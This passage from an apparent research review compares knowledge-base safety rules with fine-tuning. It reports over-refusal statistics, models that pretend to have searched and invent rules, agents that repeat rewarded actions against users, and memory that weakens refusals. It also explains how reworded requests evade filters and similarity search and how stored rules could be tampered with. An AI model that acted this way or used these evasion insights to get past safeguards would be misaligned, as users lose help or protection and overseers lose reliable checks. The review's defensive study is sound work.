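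The paper's headline results are better but less reliable. In the code domain, AutoSpec reportedly cut false alarms from 31 to 2 and raised F1 from 69.8 to 98.0. However, the figures for the expert rules imply 38 unsafe test records, while AutoSpec's imply 48, so the two may not come from the same test. For robots, AutoSpec reduced missed dangers from 35 to 3 but raised false alarms from 0 to 4. Those counts cover all 52 unsafe robot records in the dataset, even though the paper describes the test records as separate from the ones used for learning.

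AutoSpec can only learn distinctions that its predicates express. It also checks actions one at a time, so it would miss an agent that reads a password in one step and sends it out in the next, unless a predicate accounts for the earlier step. Its exceptions can be unsafe if the labelled records leave out relevant attacks. For example, if no record shows an attack through a package manager, the learning process won't detect that a new exception allows one.

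### Checking a rule before it goes live

AutoSpec's rules are easy to review. Ten practitioners rated them 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification, compared with 2.73 for a language model that had learned from the same labels. The practitioners could point to the exact condition in a rule that needed changing, but doubted that editing a prompt would change only the decisions they intended. A written rule in a chat assistant's store falls between the two, since people can read it easily but can't be sure how the model will apply it.

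A reviewer therefore needs to see what a rule changes as well as its wording. Before adding the price rule from the MENTOR example, an operator could run these checks:

1. Repeat the request that failed, along with several rewordings, to confirm that the search finds the rule and the answer improves.
2. Try legitimate requests close to it, such as aligning prices across branches or writing a compliance exercise.
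3. Run a fixed set of ordinary and harmful requests with the old store and the new one, and have a person read the answers whose outcome changed.

The second check should expose a rule that is too broad for the case that produced it. The operator can then narrow the rule or add an exemption. In an emergency, it may be worth adding a broad rule before the checks are finished, as long as it expires automatically after a few days.

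### Old rules, contradictions and rollback

Rules also go out of date, as when a law changes or a company starts publishing information it used to keep private. LiSA's evidence counts adjust too slowly to these changes. The policy with 170 supports has only two contradictions, and by the same formula it would need about 110 more before its confidence fell below 0.55. The test that keeps out weak policies therefore also keeps established ones in place long after they stop being right. Each rule should have an owner and a review date, and when the law or company policy behind a rule changes, the operator should remove the reports that reflect the old version.

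LiSA keeps all the reports and rebuilds its policies from them at every update, merging duplicates and checking again for groups with mixed decisions. Kim and colleagues chose this over adding new policies to the existing ones because overlapping policies would pile up and the result would depend on the order in which reports arrived. SafeHarbor merges rules as new records come in, so its results are more likely to depend on that order. Rebuilding doesn't determine which of two contradictory reports is right, so a person still has to decide when the disagreement is about policy.

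Versioning makes mistakes easier to find and undo. If the operator saves every version of the store and logs which version produced each answer, it can trace a sudden rise in refusals to a particular update and restore the previous version. MENTOR's snapshots already provide fixed versions to return to. When restoring a version, the operator must also restore everything computed from it, including embeddings, clusters and steering vectors, or the system might keep steering a model with a rule that the rollback removed.

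Removing one rule from the middle of the history is harder, because later merges may have copied part of it into other rules. Each entry should record the failures that produced it and the entries it came from. The operator can then delete the bad source and rebuild without discarding all the useful rules added since.

### When accumulated memory weakens safety

Testing each new entry may not be enough, because memory that has nothing to do with safety can change how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this kind of unintended change "misevolution". They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and save strategies from its attempts. Nobody tampered with the memory or changed the model's weights. But with the saved strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate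 on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The experiment compares the full memory with no memory, so it doesn't show whether the particular strategies caused the effect or whether any long block of coding advice would have done the same. It also tests memory for doing tasks, not a store of safety rules. But an agent could easily have both in its prompt, and safety rules that worked well alone might work less well beside a growing collection of task advice.

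Agents can also learn harmful behavior from good feedback. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how agents save interactions that received good feedback and later retrieve them as guides for similar situations. A customer service agent might learn that refunds please customers and start offering them to people who never asked. To test this, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the previously successful action against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed the histories to elicit this behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

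An operator should keep safety rules separate from task memory and not treat customer satisfaction as evidence that a rule is right. The operator should also repeat the safety tests on the complete agent, with its accumulated memory in the prompt, even if nobody has edited the safety store.

### Protecting the store

Anyone who can influence what enters a store can tamper with the model's behaviour, so a store that accepts outside input needs controls on how entries are added as well as on what they contain. Users' reports should go into a queue, and only authorised people or a tested process should turn them into live rules. Counting distinct reporters instead of reports prevents one user from supplying all five supports that a LiSA policy needs. New permissions should get more review than new prohibitions where a wrong approval could cause serious harm. Learned rules should never be able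 to override the most important prohibitions.

The operator should also digitally sign each approved version, so the system can detect unauthorised changes before loading it. Signing can't reveal a bad rule that someone approved by mistake, so the operator still needs the record of sources and the ability to roll back.

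## Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Rules in a knowledge base affect a model only when it reads them, whereas fine-tuning affects every request. Retrieval did better than fine-tuning in most published comparisons, but some of them used worse training material or unsuitable settings for fine-tuning. The most promising results came from training a model to use a knowledge base.

### What each method changes

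A retrieved rule changes only the model's input, while fine-tuning changes the weights that process it. Two of the comparisons below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each large matrix of weights, *W*, as it is, trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*.

The rank *r* sets the size of the small matrices, and α scales their product. Shan and colleagues used a rank of 64 and an α of 128 for the models they compared with MENTOR. At this rank, if *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while *A* and *B* together have 524,288, about 3% as many.

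An operator can keep the small matrices in a separate file and remove them to restore the original model. But no part of that file corresponds to the rule on price-fixing, because every training example adjusts the same numbers. To remove one rule reliably, the operator has to retrain the matrices without that rule's examples.

### What the model already knows

Retrieval and fine-tuning can both teach a model something new, but a model may already know a rule and fail to apply it. In *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge and behaviour separately. They turned 456 secure-coding rules from OWASP and CERT into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what a practice is, why breaking it creates a vulnerability, how to apply it and when it is relevant.

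Models scored far above chance on both sets of rules. Their clearest weakness was explaining cause and effect for CERT's C and C++ rules. They did much worse at writing programs that both worked and resisted attack. Models that knew the rules better also tended to write better code, but this doesn't prove that the knowledge helped, since a stronger model is likely to do better at both.

Some of the vulnerable programs showed no sign of the relevant practice, even though models generally know it. A retrieved rule could remind the model to apply it. Other programs appeared to follow the right principle but left the vulnerability open, because the principle didn't specify what to do at that point in the code. In those cases, the model would need advice about the particular function or setting, since repeating the principle wouldn't help. This fits SOSECURE's results, where naming the weakness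 helped GPT-4 much less than a discussion of the danger did.

According to Patir and colleagues, training can change behaviour more persistently than a prompt does, but it needs labelled examples, can reduce general ability, and works unevenly across models and types of weakness.

However, a model can't have learned some rules in training, such as a company's internal policy or a law passed last month. The store supplies these missing facts, as the legal rules did in *Align on the Fly*.

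### MENTOR against trained models

Shan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models using the same 1,500 queries from which MENTOR learned its rules. GPT-4o expanded the queries into 9,000 pairs of queries and answers by rewording them and inventing new scenarios. The table gives JSR in percent, averaged over education, finance and management:

| Model | No guidance | Fine-tuned | Rules in prompt |
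| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 | 40.5 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5 | 59.3 | 36.3 |
| Average | 77.3 | 49.9 | 31.5 |

Retrieved rules beat fine-tuning for both models in every domain. However, the fine-tuned models may have learned from poor answers, because GPT-4o wrote them and had a JSR of 83.4% without guidance. Shan and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o was given any safety rules while writing the training answers, or whether anyone removed the unsafe ones. The fine-tuned models did better than unaided GPT-4o, so the training answers may have been safer than its usual ones, but they are still a weak basis for judging what fine-tuning can do.

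The two methods also used different information. MENTOR's store includes a tree of rules written by experts, while the fine-tuning data came from the queries and GPT-4o. A fairer test would use context distillation, so that both methods draw on the same rules. Each model would answer the training queries with MENTOR's rules in its context, and the researchers would fine-tune it on the answers that passed the safety check.

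Shan and colleagues also tested three defences that train a model's internal processing more directly, all on Llama-3.1-8B. ReFAT trains the model to refuse even when its internal signal for refusal is suppressed. Representation Rerouting trains it to redirect its internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Triplet trains it to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. Their average JSRs were 36.5%, 27.3% and 30.3%, respectively, compared with 13.1% for MENTOR with up to two revisions.

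This comparison makes retrieval look better than it was. With the rules alone and no revisions, MENTOR's JSR was 26.8%, about the same as Representation Rerouting's, and an operator could also add revisions to a trained model. Steering, which applies the rules to the model's activations, reached 20.0% in a single pass. But the three trained defences mainly target deliberate attacks, and the paper describes them only as safety-aligned checkpoints, so they may have had no training on the risks in MENTOR's three domains.

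### Lost skill and unnecessary refusals

SafeHarbor and AgentAlign are more evenly matched, because Liu and colleagues used the same dataset for both. They turned it into stored rules for SafeHarbor and used it to fine-tune agents for AgentAlign. The table gives percentages on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and benign agent tasks:

| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Score on benign tasks attempted | Score on all benign tasks |
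| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | 21.6 | 0.0 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AgentAlign | 90.3 | 11.9 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SafeHarbor | 89.2 | 9.1 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| Mistral-8B, no defence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Mistral-8B, AgentAlign | 82.4 | 2.3 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-8B, SafeHarbor | 86.9 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 53.0 |

Retrieval was clearly better for Qwen2.5-7B. With either method, the agent refused about 90% of harmful requests, but fine-tuning cut its score on benign tasks by more than half. Fine-tuning seems to have damaged the agent's ability to do the work, though different training settings might have avoided this. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent became over-aligned, but excess caution can't explain most of the loss, because the agent attempted 88% of the benign tasks and scored only 23.1% on those.

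On Mistral-8B, the agent fine-tuned with AgentAlign refused far fewer benign requests than the one using SafeHarbor, but it was worse at the tasks it attempted. Their overall scores were therefore close, at 55.3% for AgentAlign and 53.0% for SafeHarbor. Which is preferable depends on the work. A user can see a refusal and rephrase the request, but might not notice that an agent has done a task badly.

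The second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, separates tasks that involve tools from attacks that use only text. SafeHarbor refused more of the tool tasks than AgentAlign did, 39.3% against 29.5% on Mistral-8B and 37.6% against 24.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. AgentAlign refused more of the text attacks, 74.7% against 71.8% on Mistral-8B and 77.4% against 71.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

SafeHarbor led on text as well when the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judged the requests, refusing 79.6% and 83.9%. One advantage of a separate check is that an operator can upgrade the judge without changing the agent, although the operator could also put the same check in front of a fine-tuned agent.

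### Two uses of the same vulnerabilities

The comparison between RESCUE and SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method, also starts from shared data, because RESCUE's store comes from SafeCoder's training examples. Shi and Zhang tested both on the 94 tasks in CodeGuard+. The table gives the percentage of generated programs that met each standard:

| Model and method | Correct and secure | Secure | Correct |
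| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, unaided | 59.7 | 65.1 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, SafeCoder | 60.3 | 68.6 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, RESCUE | 65.6 | 72.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, unaided | 51.2 | 61.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SafeCoder | 56.5 | 74.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, RESCUE | 64.8 | 72.1 | 86.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, unaided | 53.7 | 63.7 | 82.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, SafeCoder | 52.4 | 69.4 | 72.4 |
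| Llama3.1-8B, RESCUE | 56.2 | 69.7 | 77.6 |

For all three models, RESCUE produced more programs that were both correct and secure. SafeCoder made every model's code more secure, slightly more so than RESCUE on Qwen, but it reduced correctness by 5 to 10 points. RESCUE reduced correctness only for Llama.

On BigCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming, SafeCoder's training cut DeepSeek's score from 39.5% to 14.8%, while RESCUE left it at 39.1%. For Qwen and Llama, the two methods were within half a point of each other. Because only DeepSeek's score differed this much, its SafeCoder training probably went wrong. Shi and Zhang used the settings from the original SafeCoder paper, which its developers had chosen for other models. Retuning them for DeepSeek might have narrowed the gap.

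In both comparisons with matched data, fine-tuning made behaviour safer but tended to reduce skill. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't erode the model's skills, but it can still distract the model or make it refuse too often.

### When looking up a rule causes a refusal

Wang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL), includes a search tool. Qwen3-14B became much safer with this tool even without being trained to use it, but it also refused many more harmless requests.

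One likely reason is that the store contains only prohibitions. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a fictional plan to obtain the floor plan of a secure building. The model searches for rules on unauthorised access to secure facilities and retrieves rules against explaining how to bypass safety mechanisms, exploiting security flaws and leaking secrets, with similarity scores of 88.2%, 88.1% and 87.9%. None of them covers fiction. In this example the model still concluded that it could write a story without usable methods, although all three retrieved rules favoured refusal.

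Top-k retrieval returns the nearest rules even if none of them applies, unless the system sets a minimum score. A harmless request that merely sounds suspicious therefore produces a list of prohibitions, and the model has to recognise that all of them are irrelevant. Qwen3-14B often failed to do this, and its refusal rate on harmless requests from WildJailbreak rose from 1% to 19% when it had the retrieval tool.

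One possible remedy is to add exemptions to the store, as SafeHarbor does. Wang and colleagues instead trained the model to decide when to search and how to interpret the results.

### Training a model to look up rules

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from 3,429 examples that a larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote using the search tool and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected. The examples include 980 harmful requests, 1,469 harmless but sensitive ones that Qwen3-235B answered after a search, and 980 sensitive ones that it answered without searching. Training error is measured only on text that the model should write itself, so the model learns how to search and reason about the results without having to memorise the rules it finds.

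In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each of 3,423 new requests and learns to favour the higher-scoring ones. The scoring works like this:

- A safe answer to a harmful request earns 1.5 points.
- A safe answer to a harmless request earns 0.5 points, plus 1 point if the model helps instead of refusing.
- Each faulty use of the search tool costs 0.4 points.
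- An answer that pretends to have searched earns nothing.

The last penalty was necessary because untrained models sometimes invented rules and wrote as if they had looked them up.

During this stage, the model tended to search more and more. If most of its good answers happen to include a search, training reinforces searching even when a direct answer would have been just as good. Wang and colleagues counter this by giving more weight to whichever behaviour is rarer. If *N* of the *G* answers in a group share a behaviour, each of those answers gets the weight

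*w* = (*G*/*N*)^τ / *m*,

where *m* is the average of (*G*/*N*)^τ over the group and τ is 0.5. Suppose six of the eight answers used the tool and two did not. The raw values are √(8/6) ≈ 1.15 and √(8/2) = 2, and their average over the eight answers is 1.37. Each answer with a search gets a weight of about 0.85, and each direct answer gets 1.46. The method also has upper and lower limits on the weights, which this example ignores.

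The table gives the safety score followed by the over-refusal rate, both in percent. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 training examples with reasoning based on safety rules. A model trained on it learns to apply the rules without retrieving them from a store. The mixed version adds 915 harmless requests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety text | 65.7 / 6.0 | 68.9 / 5.1 | 73.8 / 5.9 |
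| STAR-1 | 90.2 / 22.0 | 91.2 / 18.9 | 92.6 / 18.8 |
| STAR-1, mixed | 83.1 / 18.2 | 84.7 / 15.2 | 88.5 / 15.0 |
| Search tool, untrained | 92.8 / 23.4 | 96.6 / 22.7 | 97.7 / 28.4 |
| Search tool, first stage | 96.0 / 16.3 | 97.2 / 15.0 | 97.6 / 17.0 |
| Search tool, both stages | 98.9 / 6.0 | 99.0 / 4.3 | 98.6 / 5.8 |

With both stages, the models were much safer than without guidance and refused no more often on average. If this result holds in other settings, it removes the main disadvantage of retrieved prohibitions. But there are two reasons to expect smaller gains in practice.

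First, Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers, provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so the models could have learned to satisfy its particular standards, including any mistakes in them. Wang and colleagues report no scores from a different judge or from people.

Second, the low over-refusal rate depends heavily on one test. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 15.6% without guidance to 7.3% after training, but the harmless training requests came from OR-Bench-80k, part of the same benchmark. Average over-refusal on the other four tests rose from 3.5% to 5.5%. This is far below the untrained model's 15.4% with the tool, but close to the 6.7% for the mixed version of STAR-1. The trained model's advantage over that version is therefore mostly in safety, where it leads by ten points.

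### Does the trained model still need the store?

STAR-1 isn't a clean comparison, because it has fewer examples and no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues therefore made a version of their own data without the searches, replacing phrases about retrieving policies with phrases such as "According to my safety guidelines". They then trained models on it in the same two stages. They criticise these models for weaker general reasoning but don't report a safety problem with them. When they skipped the first stage and used only reinforcement learning, safety was more than ten points lower. The training stages thus seem to account for much of ASCL's safety gain, and the store for less than the table suggests.

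In another experiment, Wang and colleagues deducted 0.1 points whenever Qwen3-4B searched while answering a harmless but sensitive request. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped searching when answering such requests. Its final safety score was still 98.7%, and its over-refusal rate was 5.5%, slightly lower than the 6.0% of the model trained with the rarity weights. By then, the model could apparently recognise most harmless requests in the tests without reading any rules.

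The rarity weights themselves did little for safety. Qwen3-4B did slightly better on both safety and over-refusal with standard reinforcement learning, though the weights raised its general reasoning score from 76.5% to 79.1%. Training still lowered Qwen3-14B's average on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, from 84.9% with the untrained search tool to 83.0% after both stages.

A trained model could still benefit from the store when a rule is new or specific to one organisation. The reported tests use the same 107 rules throughout, so they don't show whether the model would follow a rule added after training. Testing this would be the most useful next step, since the main reason to keep rules outside the weights is to be able to edit them.

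### Building safety into the model

The strongest argument for training is that safe behaviour shouldn't depend on retrieving the right text in time. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to train models to reason about written rules. According to Wang and colleagues, it was the first method to use context distillation for this kind of detailed reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning.

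Other researchers then built open datasets for the same purpose, including STAR-1 and SafeChain, which has 40,000 examples. TARS put more emphasis on reinforcement learning, and another project mixed refusals with mathematics problems to reduce over-refusal. Wang and colleagues object that such training teaches models to match a request to a prohibited category and then justify a refusal. STAR-1's over-refusal rates of 19% to 22% support this objection, but they come from small models and a small dataset, so they are weak evidence of how well a large developer can make the same approach work.

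In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train for safety at an earlier stage, after a model's initial training on general text but before it learns to follow instructions. Their method treats safety as part of general reasoning. The model receives about 185,000 prompts, some about safety and some ordinary tasks. For each prompt, it writes a document under a fixed set of headings: the task, the goal, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences, the best way to respond and how to verify the response. Then it writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model filters the results, and the original model trains on the remaining 200 million or so tokens.

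For a request to steal login details, the document identifies the harm to privacy and suggests helping with legitimate account recovery. For a mathematics problem, the same headings cover the solution method and the checks. These documents resemble entries in a safety knowledge base, but the model learns from them during training instead of reading them with each request.

The table gives the average attack success rate and the average score on general tasks, both in percent:

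| Model | Attacks, before | Attacks, after | General tasks, before | General tasks, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1 | 6.6 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 4.9 | 70.3 | 77.1 |

These improvements are large, but the starting models had not yet learned to follow instructions, so some of the gain on general tasks probably comes from learning to answer questions in the expected form. The averages also cover only clearly harmful requests and ordinary tasks, so a model that refused too many harmless requests that look suspicious could still score well.

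Safety from fine-tuning often fades when a developer trains the model further on data unrelated to safety. Zhao and colleagues, however, report that their models kept most of their safety after later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on general data alone. Further training doesn't change a knowledge store, but it might make the model less likely to follow what it retrieves. Lasting safety in the weights would therefore be useful even to an operator who also has a store.

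### Cost, updates and access

Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start, while retrieval adds computation to every request. Suppose a store adds 400 tokens of rules to each prompt. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one, so a single pass over Zhao and colleagues' 200 million tokens takes about as much as reading the added rules in 1.5 million requests. A popular assistant could receive that many requests in a day, but a company's internal tool might never receive that many. LoRA on a few thousand examples takes far less computation, and most of the work is then likely to be writing good examples and testing the result. The estimate for retrieval leaves out the search and any judge model, which can take more computation than reading the rules.

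The store is easier to update than a fine-tuned model, partly because its updates need less testing. A changed rule affects only the requests that retrieve it. A new round of fine-tuning can change answers on any subject, as DeepSeek's results with SafeCoder show, so the operator has to test the whole model again.

A knowledge base is also easier to audit than a fine-tuned model, because a log can record which rules the system retrieved for each answer. Reviewers can use the log to catch a model that falsely claims to have searched, though not to prove that the retrieved rules determined the answer. A model that cites a rule from memory leaves no such record. Reviewers can check its citation against the written policy, but they can't tell which training example led to a mistake.

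Access to a model's weights often determines the choice between retrieval and fine-tuning. Shi and Zhang could use RESCUE with GPT-4o-mini through its ordinary interface, which raised the share of correct and secure programs from 58.2% to 63.0%. They couldn't apply SafeCoder to it because the weights aren't public. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers can train only in the ways it allows. Mid-training needs an early version of the model, so usually only the developer can mid-train a closed model.

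### When the store is unavailable

Retrieval can fail because of an outage or because the model does not run the search. Without the retrieved rules, the model has only the safety behavior it learned in training, which may be very limited. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Mistral-8B refused none of the harmful requests on its own and 86.9% with SafeHarbor. The AgentAlign version does not depend on retrieval, so an outage would not affect its 82.4% refusal rate.

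An operator can make the system stop or hand the request to a person when the search fails. That works for outages, but not when the model wrongly skips the search. If protection against a harm must never depend on a lookup, it should also be built into the weights, as with PACT's trained floor. Before launch, an operator should run the safety tests with the store switched off to see what users could get if it fails.

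## Missing rules, disguised requests and distracting context

A system with a well-built knowledge base can still mishandle a request. The knowledge base may have no rule for the risk, the request's wording may keep the search from finding the right rule, or other text in the prompt may skew the model's decision.

### When no stored rule fits

RESCUE's store lacks many of the weakness types in its test tasks, and its average gain on those tasks was less than half its gain on the rest. The results for individual models from Shi and Zhang are less orderly. The table gives SecurePass@1 without and with RESCUE:

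| Model | Types in the store | Types not in the store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 68.2 → 78.1 | 49.3 → 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 76.8 | 44.5 → 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.6 → 73.3 | 52.8 → 55.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.2 → 64.2 | 39.5 → 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1 → 76.9 | 56.4 → 60.7 |

Only 42 tasks have uncovered types, so one task is worth 2.4 points, and two models gained less than that. Llama improved only on the uncovered types, which is odd if the benefit comes from matching knowledge. Without help, every model also did worse on the uncovered tasks, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

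Shi and Zhang suggest that many guidelines apply to more than one weakness, and that security text may prompt a model to use what it learned in training. If the second explanation is right, almost any security advice might produce some of the gain. Giving the models deliberately mismatched guidelines would test this, but the study has no such condition.

The store seems to transfer better to new programming languages. The gains in Go and JavaScript mentioned earlier were about as large as those in the languages the store covers, and larger for DeepSeek-V3. But these results don't show that the store helps with new dangers, because advice against putting raw user input into a database query is as useful in Go as in Python.

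### New scenarios and new kinds of harm

MENTOR's main test has a similar limit. Shan and colleagues used test requests with new scenarios, but these requests could come from the same broad families of risk as the learning requests, such as bullying or market manipulation. A rule learned from one form of bullying may well help with another, but it is much less clear that it would help with a dangerous medical question.

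Three outside test sets come closer to answering that. AdvBench has openly harmful requests, Med-Safety has medical ones, and FLAMES mixes stated and unstated risks. MENTOR's own rules came from education, finance and management. The table gives JSR in percent:

| Test set and model | No guidance | Rules in prompt | Up to two revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench, GPT-4o | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
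| AdvBench, Qwen3-235B | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AdvBench, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Med-Safety, GPT-4o | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Med-Safety, Qwen3-235B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Med-Safety, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| FLAMES, GPT-4o | 38.5 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| FLAMES, Qwen3-235B | 26.6 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| FLAMES, DeepSeek-R1 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 9.2 |

Even without the rules, the models rarely failed on AdvBench or Med-Safety, so those results can't show much transfer. On FLAMES, a more informative test, the rules cut the average JSR by about half, from 34.6% to 16.7%. They cut it by 86% on MENTOR's own test for the same three models, so they helped considerably less on unfamiliar requests.

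Revision halved the remaining failures on FLAMES, to 8.1%. The evaluator can catch problems that no rule covers because it doesn't consult the store. However, DeepSeek-V3 again both triggered the revisions and scored the results, and the outside judges rescored only the main test.

Some of the improvement on FLAMES could also come from added caution rather than the content of the rules. On the main test, a self-reminder with no specific rules achieved most of MENTOR's reduction. Shan and colleagues don't report results for a self-reminder on the outside sets, or what happens when the retrieved rules come from the wrong domain.

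Adding more rules doesn't reliably fill gaps in coverage. Liu and colleagues built SafeHarbor's memory from between 250 and 2,000 attack records, without the step that disguises the records or the network that computes the harm score. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87.5% of harmful requests with the smallest memory and 89.2% with the largest, a difference of about three requests. It refused 19.3% of benign requests with 250 records, 8.0% with 1,000, and 14.2% with 1,500 or more. They attribute the rise after 1,000 records to too many raw attacks making the model overly cautious. Checking which kinds of harm the store lacks is therefore a better way for an operator to judge coverage than counting entries.

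### Requests that hide their purpose

A store may have the right rule and still miss a request that someone has worded to look innocent. Liu and colleagues measured how well five models used as filters detected attacks before and after a language model reworded them:

| Filter | Original attacks detected (%) | Reworded attacks detected (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard | 90.4 | 29.8 |
| Mistral-8B | 99.4 | 72.6 |
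| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100.0 | 86.9 |

LlamaGuard did far worse than the general models, but part of their lead may come from refusing too readily, since a model that refuses many harmless requests will also catch many disguised attacks. In a separate test without retrieved rules, the four general models wrongly refused between 42% and 56% of harmless requests, compared with 13.5% for LlamaGuard.

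Liu and colleagues don't report checking that every reworded request was still harmful. If rewording made some of them harmless, a filter was right to let those through. The test also didn't include SafeHarbor as one of the filters, so it doesn't show whether SafeHarbor's rules make reworded attacks easier to catch because they come from such attacks.

Similarity search has the same weakness, because an embedding represents the innocent wording as well as the harmful purpose. Suppose the purpose has the vector (1, 0), the cover story has the vector (0, 1), and the request combines them with weights *a* and *b*. After scaling to length 1, its similarity to a rule against the harmful purpose is

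*a* / √(*a*² + *b*²),

and its similarity to a harmless example on the subject of the cover story is *b* / √(*a*² + *b*²).

| Weight of cover story relative to purpose | Similarity to the prohibition | Similarity to the harmless example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The purpose is the same in every row, but the prohibition becomes harder to find. SafeHarbor's fast path requires a benign score above 0.65, and the request would exceed that once the two weights were equal. Only the harm score could then send it to the judge. Real embeddings don't combine meanings this neatly, but extra harmless text can shift them in the same direction.

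Storing examples of known disguises helps when attackers reuse the same wording. For new wording, a system can have a model infer the user's possible goal and search with that instead. The closest direct comparison comes from RESCUE, where searching by the likely cause of a vulnerability worked better than searching by similar code, although the tasks only left the danger unmentioned and were not deliberately disguised.

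MENTOR's requests are a better match for the problem. Experts accepted a request only if it didn't ask for harm outright but the risk was clear from something like the user's role, a professional duty or the likely consequences. MENTOR's search, in which a model reasons about each request, worked well on these requests. But Shan and colleagues didn't try a similarity search over the same rules, so it's unclear how much of this success came from the reasoning.

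Searching on inferred intent depends on the model that infers it, and GPT-4o missed 18% of the reworded attacks. But even if the model considers a harmful purpose merely possible, the system can retrieve the relevant rule and leave the decision to the judge. This would also retrieve more prohibitions for innocent requests, with the risk of over-refusal described earlier. Searching with both the original words and the inferred purpose is a sensible compromise.

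### Harmless passages that change a verdict

The model that makes the decision may also read text unrelated to safety. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds documents to the prompt to help answer a question. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a guardrail's verdict.

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and used BM25 to find five Wikipedia passages for each. Five guardrails then judged every request with and without the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, open models from OpenAI that the researchers prompted to act as guardrails. To test how well the guardrails check answers, the researchers also collected 54,179 answers from eight models. Each guardrail judged each answer twice,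 once with the request alone and once with the passages added.

The flip rate is the percentage of cases in which the two verdicts differ. It doesn't indicate which verdict is right, so She and colleagues also measured how many flips replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one:

| What the guardrail judged | Average flip rate | Flips from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | 72% |
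| Answers to harmful requests | 8.4% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |
| Harmless requests | About 14% | 33% |

The passages tended to push verdicts on requests towards "safe". As a result, guardrails missed about seven percentage points more of the harmful requests, but raised fewer false alarms on 1,569 harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a longer prompt makes them uncertain.

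The most stable guardrail on one task was not always the most stable on another. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of harmful requests, more than any other guardrail, but changed it least often on harmless ones. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable at judging requests but the least stable at judging answers, where it changed its verdict in about 15% of cases. Operators therefore need to test a guardrail on the task they will use it for.

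### What affects the flips

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When GPT-oss-20B judged answers, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other guardrails' flip rates changed even less. More passages could still make the flips more harmful. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful requests went from right to wrong, so flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out. With ten passages, 95% went from right to wrong.

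She and her colleagues conclude that the length of the context is probably not the main cause. However, the passages came inside a template that also included an instruction to answer the question using the model's own knowledge and the documents. The comparison without passages had no template, so the template itself may have caused some of the flips. That would help explain why the first passage mattered so much more than the others. Running the template without passages would show whether it causes flips.

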